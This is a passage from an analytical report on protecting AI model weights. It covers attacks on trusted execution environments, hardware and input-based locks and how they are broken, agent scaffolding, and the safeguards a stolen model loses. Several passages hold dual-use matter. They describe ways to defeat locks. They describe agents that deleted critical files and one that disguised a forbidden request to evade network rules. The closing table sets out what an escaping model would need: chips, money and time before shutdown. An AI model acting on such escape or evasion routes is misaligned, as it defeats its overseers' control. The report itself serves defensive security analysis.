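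Neither Intel nor AMD plans to release a fix, according to SC Media. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, says that a real fix requires changing the part of the processor that encrypts memory. Servers already in use will therefore probably stay vulnerable until their owners replace them. These chips also fail RAND's condition that the trusted execution environment resist physical attacks.

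The usual reply is that few people can get near the machines. *TEE Anchor* points out that TEE.fail and Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, both require someone to install a device inside the server, so they are harder to carry out in a tightly guarded data centre. This is a strong reply to the most common kinds of theft, because a remote intruder cannot install the device, however cheap it is. None of the four leaks of 2022 to 2024 seems to have involved tampering with a server.

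The reply is weaker when the developer wants protection from the people who have physical access. Confidential computing is supposed to let a developer use another company's data centre without trusting its staff. If anyone who can open the server can defeat the protection, the developer has to trust the data centre's staff and guards. When Gemini runs on a customer's premises, the customer controls the building and may be the attacker.

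An attacker could also use a stolen attestation key on a different machine. They could buy a server of an approved type, extract its key in private and use it to pass off an unprotected machine as a trusted one. If the key service accepts any genuine chip of that type, the guards at the developer's data centre would not prevent this. OpenAI's idea of encrypting weights for particular GPUs would help, because the attacker's server would not contain one of those GPUs. The attacker would then need to access a machine that did.

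That is probably a serious obstacle for an individual or a criminal group working over the internet, and stealing a readable copy or an administrator's password would be easier. A state has more options, including recruiting a technician at the data centre. OpenAI's 2024 proposals address such insiders with older methods, such as requiring two people for sensitive work and banning storage devices from entering or leaving the building.

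## Altering weights so that they fail on other hardware

Encryption protects weights only until someone obtains an unencrypted copy, which works on any suitable machine. Hardware locks change the weights themselves, so that the copy a developer distributes works badly or not at all on the wrong chips.

The main study of the idea, *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* by Clifford and colleagues, assumes that a thief has the altered weights and knows the architecture but cannot use an approved machine. They suggest uses such as tying a diagnostic model to a particular MRI scanner. They built and tested soft locks, which hamper a model on other hardware, and hard locks, which stop it from working there.

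### Soft locks

Soft locks exploit differences in the shortcuts that chips support, such as quantisation and pruning. Pruning here means setting the smallest weights to zero so that the chip can skip them. Only about half of the ten AI chips in the study have built-in support for skipping zeros.

To make a soft lock, the developer takes a finished model and trains it a little further. Ordinary training tries to reduce a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. Clifford and colleagues use a loss with two parts:

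loss = error at the authorised setting + λ × (ε − error at the unauthorised setting)²

The first part of the sum is the ordinary training loss, which shrinks as the model gives better answers at the authorised setting, for example with no pruning. The second part shrinks as the error at the unauthorised setting, for example with half the weights pruned, gets closer to ε, a target the developer chooses. The number λ controls how much the second part counts. Reducing the sum therefore makes the same weights work well at the authorised setting and badly at the unauthorised one.

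The researchers set λ to 1 and the target error ε to 5. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over ten categories scores about 2.3 on the usual error measure, so an error of 5 is worse than guessing. They tried this on three image classifiers and on BERT, a small language model used to classify sentences. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and task | Authorised → unauthorised setting | Authorised accuracy | Unauthorised accuracy | Guessing |
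|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 10 kinds of object | Unpruned → 25% pruned | 93% | 10% | 10% |
| ResNet18, 100 kinds of object | Unpruned → 25% pruned | 76% | 1% | 1% |
| BERT, positive or negative reviews | Unpruned → 25% pruned | 93% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50, 10 kinds of object | 16-bit custom float → 8-bit integer | 91% | 10% | 10% |
| ResNet18, 10 kinds of object | 16-bit float → 8-bit integer | 90% | 28% | 10% |
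| ResNet18, 10 kinds of object | 8-bit integer → 8-bit float | 47% | 41% | 10% |

Pruning a quarter of the weights lowered the unlocked models' accuracy by about one percentage point at most, so the lock caused nearly all of the drop in the locked models. The locks based on number formats were less consistent, and several left the model's accuracy well above that of guessing.

The lock in the last row failed. Training could not separate the two 8-bit formats, and it also ruined the model's accuracy in the authorised one. Clifford and colleagues think the formats represent numbers too similarly for this method to work. This is a serious gap, because a thief's chip may well differ from the developer's only in which 8-bit format it supports.

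A lock against one level of pruning did little against other levels. The exception was a lock against pruning 5% of the weights, which also degraded the model at higher levels. But it was the hardest lock to train, and it lowered ResNet50's authorised accuracy on a flower-recognition task by about ten percentage points. A frontier developer would be very reluctant to give up that much accuracy.

### Running or repairing a soft-locked model

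A soft-locked model still works properly at its authorised setting. A thief whose chip lacks the right feature can imitate it in software, which restores accuracy but takes longer. Imitation can be very inefficient, but the slowdown was modest when Clifford and colleagues timed it on OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights. Throughput fell from 3,505 to 1,865 tokens a second with an imitated number format, and from 4,692 to 2,468 with imitated pruning.

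That is roughly a twofold slowdown. A five-hour job on the sixteen rented chips that Kimi K3 needs would take ten hours and cost just under $700. The measurement covers only how fast the model reads its input, and the slowdown for writing text might be different. The researchers never locked OPT-2.7B, so the test gives no evidence that a soft lock would damage a model that generates text.

A thief could also try to remove the lock by training the model further. In the tests on image classifiers, models locked against 50% pruning regained most of their accuracy after about five epochs (passes through the training data). Models locked against 5% or 25% pruning did not return to the accuracy of an unlocked model. A method that takes much less compute than retraining recovered a lot of accuracy in some set-ups and hardly any in others, depending on how the developer had trained the lock.

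Clifford and colleagues point out that retraining requires suitable data, which a thief may not have. This is probably a smaller obstacle for a language model than for a medical classifier, because text is plentiful.

A soft lock would be most useful for stopping people from shrinking a stolen model. LLaMA 65B fitted on a laptop in 2023 only because it was quantised. At 16 bits per weight it would have taken up 130 GB. A lock that made the quantised version useless would have kept the model off that laptop, but it would also have prevented Meta from offering a quantised version of its own. The lock would have worked only until someone with a server removed it and published the unlocked model for everyone else to download.

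### Hard locks

A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key that the software works out afresh from the chip whenever it loads the model. On the approved chip the key is right and the weights come out correctly. On any other chip the key is wrong and they come out as noise. Clifford and colleagues propose three sources for the key, which they call fingerprints:

- **Timing.** The software counts how many clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers together repeatedly. The result is a five-digit hexadecimal number, so there are at most about a million possible keys.
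- **Rounding errors.** Chips round off long calculations slightly differently. The software runs a fixed calculation and turns the accumulated error into a key.
- **Physical irregularities.** When some GPUs switch on, part of their memory starts in a pattern of zeros and ones that is peculiar to that chip. The pattern can supply more than 256 bits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ keys.

Scrambling a small image classifier cut its accuracy from 95.4% to 10%, the level of guessing. Unscrambling it with the wrong key left accuracy at 10%, while the right key restored it to 95.4%. Unscrambling took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds and happened only when the model loaded, so it did not slow the model's answers.

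The researchers compared three ways of scrambling the weights. With ordinary encryption, a thief can quickly discard a wrong key because the weights it produces don't look real. With the other two methods, wrong guesses produce plausible-looking weights, so the thief has to run the model to check each one, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

For the small classifier, trying all million timing keys would take between four days and a month of processor time, so the keys offer little protection. The same search would take far more processor time for a frontier model, but there would probably be fewer than a million keys to try, since Clifford and colleagues give that figure only as an upper limit.

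Some chips also share a timing fingerprint. Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre card, had the same one as the RTX 4080, a gaming card. The rounding-error fingerprints were more distinctive, but another data-centre card, the A40, shared one with the RTX 3090 Ti. A model locked to one of these data-centre cards would also run on the matching gaming card, if it fitted into memory.

Even a fingerprint unique to one GPU model would not stop a thief who could buy or rent that GPU. To be much of an obstacle, the lock would have to depend on a chip that only the developer has or on the irregularities of individual chips.

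The fingerprints can also change when they should stay the same. Nvidia's H100 had different timing fingerprints under older and newer versions of its software, so a routine update could lock the developer out of its own model. Clifford and colleagues suggest allowing some tolerance, but the lock would then accept more machines.

They write that "none of the mechanisms described in this paper on their own provide security". They intend both kinds of lock to supplement encryption and trusted execution environments, particularly where nobody wants to manage keys or buy special hardware.

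### Binding weights to one physical chip

A physically unclonable function makes a key from the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same design. The software sends the chip a challenge, such as a memory address, and the response depends on these differences, which even the manufacturer can't reproduce. A second chip gives a different response to the same challenge. The chip produces the key on demand, so the key doesn't have to be stored where someone could steal it.

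Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues used this to protect models in factory machines, where a competitor might clone the hardware and copy the software (*A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property in Neural Network Models*, 2026; presented at a conference in 2024). They encrypted only some of the weights in one layer of a model, which saves time when the machine decrypts them.

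They tried this on four small models, which recognised handwritten digits, types of clothing, spoken commands and the mood of film reviews. The layers they encrypted had between about 16,000 and 100,000 weights. Encrypting 5% of a layer significantly reduced accuracy in all four models. The film-review model did no better than guessing when 10–20% was encrypted, and the researchers considered about 20% enough in general. The model they tested with the right key regained its full accuracy.

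The test used a simulated function instead of a real chip, and it covered only a thief who has the files but cannot query the approved machine. Dorfmeister and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can query that machine can decrypt the model. Their program also leaves the decrypted weights in ordinary memory after loading, where the machine's operator could read them. *Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024), a summary by SCCH, the Austrian research centre where the group works, lists retraining a partly encrypted model as a major threat.

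The method also stores 12 bytes of extra data for every encrypted weight. Encrypting a fifth of Kimi K3's weights this way would add 6.7 TB, more than four times the size of the model. A more compact format or a smaller selection of weights would reduce the extra data, but the prototype is far from handling a frontier model.

Reading a key from a real chip can also be error-prone and slow. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) reviews 37 designs that use a device's existing parts. A chip's response varies slightly between readings, so the software has to correct errors before it can use the response as a key. In one design based on GPU calculation errors, about 10% of the bits differed between readings of the same chip. Memory that reveals its pattern only at start-up normally requires a restart, while other memory-based designs take from a few milliseconds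 to several minutes to produce a response.

Li and Merchant found that nobody had demonstrated any of the processor-based designs on an unmodified commercial processor. They also warn that an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to query the function repeatedly, or record its responses and replay them. A trusted execution environment is designed to keep the operating system away from the key, so a physically unclonable function would work better inside one than as a replacement for it.

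### The Hardware Protected Neural Network

*Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) describes an older scheme, the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), which trains a model to depend on a secret key inside the approved chip. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and passes on a result. HPNN assigns one bit of the key to each neuron in a selected set. If the bit is 1, the chip reverses the sign of that neuron's sum.

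The developer trains the model with these reversals in place, so the weights work as intended only with the key. The developer can then publish the weights, and only people with an approved chip should be able to use them properly. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that accuracy dropped by 73–80% without the key.

The lock was weaker against an attacker who had some of the training data. *Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) cites figures from the HPNN paper for locked models retrained on a tenth of the original data. These models reached 82% accuracy on pictures of clothing and 79% on pictures of ten kinds of object, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. *Deep-Lock* describes a rival scheme that encrypts every weight, and its locked models stayed at the level of guessing after similar retraining. But even a new network trained on that much data should do better than guessing,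 so the retraining was probably not a strong test.

In 2024, Li, Zhao and colleagues recovered the HPNN key itself in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*. They tested four networks with three key lengths each and recovered every bit of the key in all 12 cases. On one workstation with one graphics card, the fastest attack took less than a second and the slowest less than two hours. The largest key had 196 bits, far too many to guess.

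The lock hardly worked on the two larger networks, which a thief could have used without the right key. ResNet, an image classifier, still averaged about 95% accuracy with wrong keys, almost the same as with the right one. A vision transformer, whose design is closer to that of a language model, fell only from 98.9% to 98.0% even with the longest key.

Oesch and colleagues conclude in their November 2026 review that keeping the key secret isn't enough. The attackers used the locked model's architecture and weights, along with the scores a working copy returned for chosen inputs, and never read the key from the chip. A lock that stops people from copying a model to other hardware may therefore fail against someone who reconstructs usable weights. It also doesn't stop someone who keeps using an approved device.

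For a commercial language model, the developer's paid service is a working copy that anyone can query. Many of these services return text without the full scores, which might make attacks that rely on scores harder. But a developer that sold approved chips or servers to customers could not count on this protection.

### Locks that depend on the input

Other researchers have trained models to work only when the input contains something that acts as a key. These locks are easy to apply to a language model because they need no change to the chip or the inference software.

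The best-known examples are password-locked models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They wanted to know whether developers could uncover a model's hidden abilities. Training on a few high-quality examples was often enough to restore the hidden ability in full, and could also restore other abilities locked with a different password. Developers can use such training to test their own models, but it also makes a password lock less reliable as protection.

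Non-transferable learning, introduced by Wang and colleagues in 2022, trains a model to do well on one type of data and badly on others. A developer could, for example, make an image classifier work only on pictures that carry a hidden mark. In 2024, Hong and colleagues showed that an attacker with a small part of the original training data could restore much of the lost accuracy.

*Authority Backdoor* (2025) describes a version in which the approved device supplies the hidden signal. The locked ResNet-18 classifier was 94% accurate with the signal and 6% accurate without it. A strengthened version stayed at about 9% accuracy, roughly chance, after an attack designed to defeat it. Nobody appears to have tested the strengthened version on a large language model.

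Developers also update their models often, which may remove the lock by accident. According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), adapting a locked model to a new kind of task often invalidates the lock and gives an attacker full access again. The developer then has to lock the model again and redistribute it. The paper proposes a lock designed to survive updates.

A different approach is to make retraining require much more computing resources. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes changes to a language model that do this while preserving its normal output. None of the attacks tested in the paper brought the requirement back down. The model still runs on any hardware, so this isn't a form of environment dependence. But a developer might be able to combine these changes with a soft lock, which a thief would otherwise remove by retraining.

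### From small models to frontier models

Most research on hardware locks concerns small models on devices such as cameras and factory machines. The table lists the largest model each group locked.

| Lock | Largest model locked | Weights | Approved hardware in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft lock, Clifford and colleagues | BERT | About 110 million | Settings imitated in software |
| Hard lock, Clifford and colleagues | ResNet18 | About 11 million | Fingerprints from real GPUs |
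| Physically unclonable function, Dorfmeister and colleagues | Image classifiers | 100,352 in the locked layer | Simulated |
| LLA | Minitron 8B | 8 billion | Proposed circuit, not a finished chip |

The test of LLA, a newer lock from the group that recovered the HPNN keys, comes closest to a frontier language model, although Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights as the largest model in that test. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) began by applying HPNN to four language models with 4 to 8 billion weights, and found that wrong keys caused only a slight loss of performance in most cases.

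A likely reason is that large models contain a lot of redundancy. *LLA* cites earlier work in which removing a quarter of the layers from a version of Llama 2 made it only slightly worse. The same redundancy lets people compress stolen models, and a lock that disturbs weights or neurons at random may have very little effect. The results from small classifiers, which collapsed after minor changes, therefore may not apply to frontier models.

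Li and colleagues got around this by focusing on the few neurons that produce unusually large values, because these matter far more than the rest. The locked model needs a chip with an extra circuit that rearranges the values from those neurons according to a secret key. Without the right key, all four models became useless in every configuration tested. Even with a 7,168-bit key, the lock added less than 0.1% to the computation.

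Attacks on LLA recovered at most 86% of the rearrangement for the smallest lock and 38% for the largest, and never restored the original model. Li and colleagues expect the lock to work better on larger models, which tend to have more of these unusual values. But they limited each attack to two hours on a workstation, whereas a state or a well-funded company could run one for months on thousands of chips. They also concede that an attacker with enough computing power might train a replacement for the whole part of the model that contains the lock.

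The evidence from language models indicates that a lock designed for large models can make an unmodified copy useless with almost no loss of speed. It is unknown how long such a lock would withstand a capable attacker, because nobody has published a serious attempt to break one on a model near the frontier.

Individuals would find such a lock hardest to remove, since they can't afford to retrain a model with a trillion weights. A funded group might need months of work and a large computing budget to remove it, and could then sell or publish the repaired model. A state could probably remove it with routine engineering. Even so, a delay of a few months would erase much of a stolen model's lead over freely downloadable ones.

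The lock would also have to work in the developer's own data centres. Anthropic, for example, would need a separate lock for each of the three types of chip it uses. If a developer tied the weights to individual chips, it would have to prepare new copies as chips failed or it added servers. LLA avoids this by putting the same key in every approved chip, but then one extracted key would unlock the model everywhere.

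The most extreme option is to build the weights permanently into the chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that the company Taalas makes chips that each run a single model, at about 17,000 tokens a second per user, roughly ten times the speed of a GPU. Someone who stole such a chip could use it but would have no file to copy to other machines. The developer would need new chips for every new model, which is expensive when models are out of date within months.

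### The unlocked original

With most of these methods, the developer trains the model in the ordinary way and adds the lock before deployment, so a thief who reaches the training systems can take the unlocked original. Encryption that covers only inference has the same weakness.

Deleting the original model would help, and Clifford and colleagues say a developer no longer needs it once the soft-locked version exists. But the developer may need the original to prepare the model for another type of chip, and deleting it would hamper further training and research, as it would with encrypted weights. Dorfmeister and colleagues themselves suggest going back to the unencrypted model if the hardware that supplies the key fails.

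HPNN is an exception, because the developer trains the model with the key from the beginning, so an unlocked version never exists. But every machine used in training then needs the key, and for a frontier model that means thousands of chips. A thief who can copy weights from those machines might be able to copy the key as well. Taalas' chips don't remove the problem either, since the weights must exist as an ordinary file before anyone can build them into a chip.

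## Dependence on scaffolding

A thief with readable weights and a working inference stack can use the model to generate text, which is enough to get answers to questions. To make the model break into a network or repair a large program, the thief also needs scaffolding, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. If developers' scaffolding were much better than anything a thief could get, a stolen model would be less capable than the same model in its developer's product.

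### What scaffolding does during a run

At the start of a run, the scaffolding sends the model the task, standing instructions and a description of the tools it may use. The model replies with its first tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After each call, the scaffolding sends back the whole conversation so far, including the tool's output, until the model marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens.

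The conversation can outgrow the amount of text the model can take in at once. Many agents therefore use compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with shorter text.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three agents that handle these jobs differently ("harness" is another word for scaffolding). mini-SWE-agent is a small open-source program that gives the model one tool, a command line, and never shortens the conversation. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, and shorten the conversation through compaction. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

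A single answer needs none of this. DeepSeek's report on one of its open-weight models, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives a score of 90.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, without any tools. Scaffolding can even get in the way of short tasks. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), models had to write one function for an existing program. A model with 32 billion weights scored 66.6 when it worked without scaffolding, but only 39.6 when it had ten steps and had to look up the files itself. (A 7-billion-weight version did better with the scaffolding.)

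In a long task, each step depends on what earlier steps revealed. One of AISI's hacking tests, for example, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attacker has to discover what is on the network before choosing what to do next, so no single reply could contain the whole attack. Better scaffolding has consistently improved models' results on AISI's hacking tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

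### One model in different scaffolding

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether AI companies' own agents do better than METR's usual scaffolding. It compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. It also compares GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 in Triframe, which has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before each step.

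METR resampled its results many times to see how much chance mattered. Claude Code outperformed ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex outperformed Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, but METR tests them with no user present. In these tests, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, although nobody was there to respond. A thief running an unattended attack would also have no user present, so features designed for interactive use might not help them much.

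Liu and Han used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems from GitHub in which automated tests check the agent's fix. They also repeated many runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with two figures where they ran the same combination twice.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
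| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6 | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 |

Averaged over these four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On a separate set of the 45 hardest problems, switching scaffolding typically changed the outcome for 13% of problems, the same share as rerunning the same model with the same scaffolding. Switching the model changed the outcome for 26%.

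There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds, probably because it doesn't let the model continue a reply that reaches the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest problems. Scaffolding also affected cost, as a run with GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode and did not detectably improve results.

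*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of Kimi K3, which solved between 96.0% and 97.7% of 642 software tasks in each of three open-source agents. GLM-5.3 solved between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Inkling, a weaker model, solved between 84.1% and 91.6%. The choice of scaffolding accounted for 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model. However, scores so close to 100% leave little room for scaffolding to make a difference.

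Other comparisons have found much larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of software problems in one agent and 34% in another, while GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. According to the paper, different teams built these agents with different budgets, so the scores can't be used to tell which parts mattered. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the model MiniMax M3 scored 18 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2's command-line tasks in the agent OpenCode than in DeepAgents. The best agent varied by model.

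Some of these gaps may be differences in speed. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI models on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench in Codex and in Terminus-2, a basic open-source agent. With the normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, and its smaller version scored about 30 points higher. With up to 32 times as long, the 20-point gap closed and the 30-point gap shrank to 5. A thief with slower scaffolding might therefore get the same result later and at a higher cost.

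Poor scaffolding can severely reduce a good model's performance. But a thief can try several agents and keep the best one, and in most of these comparisons a free agent was the best or close to it. A thief who chooses an agent carelessly could therefore lose a lot of ability, but the large gaps don't mean that this loss is unavoidable.

### Models trained inside one product

Developers increasingly train models by having them work as agents, and a model might come to rely on the scaffolding it practised in. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested this in *DCAS* with small open-weight models. Most public training data for coding agents comes from OpenHands, an open-source agent. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems that two such models solved, with each listed below the model it was trained from.

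| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, trained from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model lost 29 points when run in mini-SWE-agent instead of OpenHands. SWE-Lego almost stopped working in OpenCode, which could not read the format of its tool calls. The original models varied less across agents, so Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training in one agent causes such drops.

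That is true in percentage points, but Qwen3-32B lost proportionally more than the Nebius model from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent, so part of the drop may be because mini-SWE-agent is hard for small models in general. The extra training still helped in seven of the eight comparisons, all except SWE-Lego in OpenCode.

*CoTrace* (2026) reports a similar effect for a model that solved 35.0% of another set of software problems in the scaffolding developed alongside it, but only 24.7% in mini-SWE-agent. In the unfamiliar scaffolding, it ended many more runs without producing any fix.

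A developer can reduce this reliance by training a model in several agents. DeepSeek did so, and the *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* report gives results for eight set-ups. Depending on the set-up, the model solved 65.5% to 74.2% of the problems in one software test and 84.1% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its best score on the software test came with mini-SWE-agent, not DeepSeek's own scaffolding. DeepSeek wants customers to use its model in whatever agent they like, so it has an interest in showing that the model adapts well.

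The same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did much worse on a task in *kw-bench* (Salapa, 2026) that asks an agent to reconstruct five years of a fictional company's sales-tax records from messy files. It scored 0.54 out of 1 in OpenCode and 0.53 in another independent agent, but zero in both Claude Code and Codex. Salapa attributes the zeros partly to tools and default settings designed for Anthropic's and OpenAI's own models. This is only one task, but it shows that a model can do well in an agent on average and still fail completely on a particular job. Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost full marks in both agents it was tested in, one of which was not Anthropic's.

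Leading closed models show little sign of depending strongly on their developer's scaffolding. Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest problems in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

A developer could try to make a model depend on its scaffolding on purpose, perhaps by training it to work only with private tool formats. None of these studies tested that. Further training would probably weaken the dependence, as it did with password-locked models. Thangarajah and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on just 576 successful runs in Claude Code. Its score rose from 42.8% to 52.8% in Claude Code, and by 1.6 points in OpenCode and 3.8 points in mini-SWE-agent, neither of which was used in the training. Retraining a frontier model would take far more computing power, but a funded group could probably afford a small amount of retraining.

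### How hard scaffolding is to replace

The accidental release of Claude Code's source code in March 2026 shows how quickly private scaffolding can spread. A new version of the program included a debugging file from which anyone could recover the readable code. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) reports that Chaofan Shou, an intern at Solayer Labs, had posted the discovery with a download link by 4:23 am New York time on 31 March. Within hours, people had copied the code across GitHub.

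Anthropic quickly withdrew the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The company had accidentally revealed its upcoming Mythos model only days earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*).

The exposed code was probably worth more to Anthropic's competitors than it would be to someone with stolen weights. Anthropic distributes Claude Code to customers, who install it on their own computers. Thangarajah and colleagues ran other companies' models in an unmodified copy, and needed only software that translated messages between Claude Code and the model.

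A thief could also use far simpler scaffolding. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, which is only about 100 lines long, and 77.6% with the much larger OpenHands. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffolding. The scores come from different teams, but they suggest that newer models need less help from scaffolding to do this kind of work.

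Hacking does not seem to require specialised scaffolding either. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built several agents for 30 web-hacking challenges and compared them with Claude Code. Claude Code solved 19, about as many as the purpose-built agents.

More computing power and better models can partly make up for simple scaffolding. On AISI's 32-step network attack, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and this required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. But AISI also says that models could do more than they did with the simple setup in its tests, so a skilled attacker would still gain from improving the scaffolding.

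AI can also do some of that work. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that automatically improved an agent's scaffolding through repeated tests with GPT-5.4. The improved scaffolding also raised the scores of models not used in the process, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 10.1 points. A thief could use the stolen model to improve its own scaffolding.

Systems that coordinate many agents may be harder to replace. The *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* report describes a mode where a lead agent gives tasks to teammates and combines their work. Within eight hours, the team got 30% of the programs in one test nearly complete, compared with 20% for a single agent. DeepSeek had trained the model to work in such teams, and the team and the single agent had the same amount of time but not the same amount of computing. If a developer kept a system like this private, someone who stole the model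 would lack some of the advantage until they built their own system.

An individual can download good, free agent scaffolding in minutes, so the need for scaffolding causes almost no delay for ordinary software or hacking tasks. A funded group or state could spend some time adapting it to a stolen model, and would probably recover most of any performance the model lost without its original scaffolding.

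### Services that stay with the developer

Besides its weights and scaffolding, a commercial AI product may use a search index, a customer's private files or paid databases, none of which a thief obtains by copying the weights.

Tools and outside information can greatly improve a model's performance. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, the *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* report gives its model 36.8% without tools and 63.9% with them. Kimi K3 rose from 43.5% to 59.8%, while Claude Opus 5 rose only from 56.3% to 63.6%. Some of these gains probably came from running calculations, which a thief could do equally well on their own computer.

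Web access can also make a model seem more capable than it is. While preparing their software test, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. A stolen model without internet access might therefore do noticeably worse than its published scores suggest, at least on problems whose answers are online.

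Most thieves would have internet access, though, and could pay for a search service. Private data would be harder to replace. For example, a model stolen from a drug company's supplier would not come with the drug company's unpublished results. A lack of private data hardly limits hacking, because much of the information an attacker needs is on the target's network, where the agent can collect it during the attack.

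### Losing the developer's safeguards

Developers also run classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. When a model is stolen, these stay behind too, along with the developer's monitoring and its power to close accounts, and the thief is better off without them. AISI points out that people can reach a closed model only through interfaces its developer controls, and these safeguards depend on that.

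A developer that publishes its weights has already given up most of these controls. The *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* report describes the model as the best open-weight model at hacking tasks and encourages people to use that ability responsibly, but DeepSeek cannot enforce this when they run the model on their own machines.

Moving a model can therefore make it less capable and more harmful at the same time. A rough calculation shows how the two effects combine:

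successful attacks = attempts × share the safeguards let through × success rate

Suppose people make 100 attempts to misuse a model on its developer's service. The safeguards block 90, and the model succeeds in 60% of the rest, so six attempts succeed. A stolen copy in worse scaffolding might succeed only 45% of the time, but with no safeguards to block any attempts, 45 out of 100 would succeed.

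These numbers are invented, and a thief with few chips might manage fewer attempts. But for the same number of attempts, the move reduces successful attacks only if the success rate falls by a larger proportion than the share of attempts the safeguards block. In this example, it would have to fall below 6%. Among the scaffolding comparisons, only outright failures, such as SWE-Lego's unreadable tool calls in OpenCode, came close to a drop that large. A thief would soon notice a failure like that and switch to another agent.

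Developers' controls also limit damage that agents do without being told to. During training, DeepSeek's agents exploited recently disclosed software flaws and deleted critical system files, so the company restricts what each agent can do and which networks it can reach. In Dan and colleagues' tests, a Gemini model disguised a forbidden request as traffic to its own model server, and the network rules blocked it. A thief who runs an agent on a rented server may have no such rules, and might not notice if the agent went well beyond its instructions.

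## What an escaped model would have to find

A thief who steals weights can buy or rent a server to run them on. A model that escapes on its own has to do this without a legal identity or any way to handle equipment.

| Need | Human thief | Escaping model |
|---|---|---|
| A readable copy of the weights | Has to break in or recruit an insider | May already have access to the developer's systems, if it works there as an agent |
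| Enough linked chips | Can buy, rent or hijack them | Can rent or hijack them, or get a person to provide them |
| A working inference stack | Can spend months on a port | Has to get the copy running before the developer shuts down the original |
| Money or stolen access | May have savings, an income and accomplices | Has to earn, steal or be given money, and pass a provider's checks on customers |
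| Time before shutdown | Can keep the model on privately owned machines | Runs on machines that their owners can switch off |

The copy also needs scaffolding, but that is the easiest need to meet.

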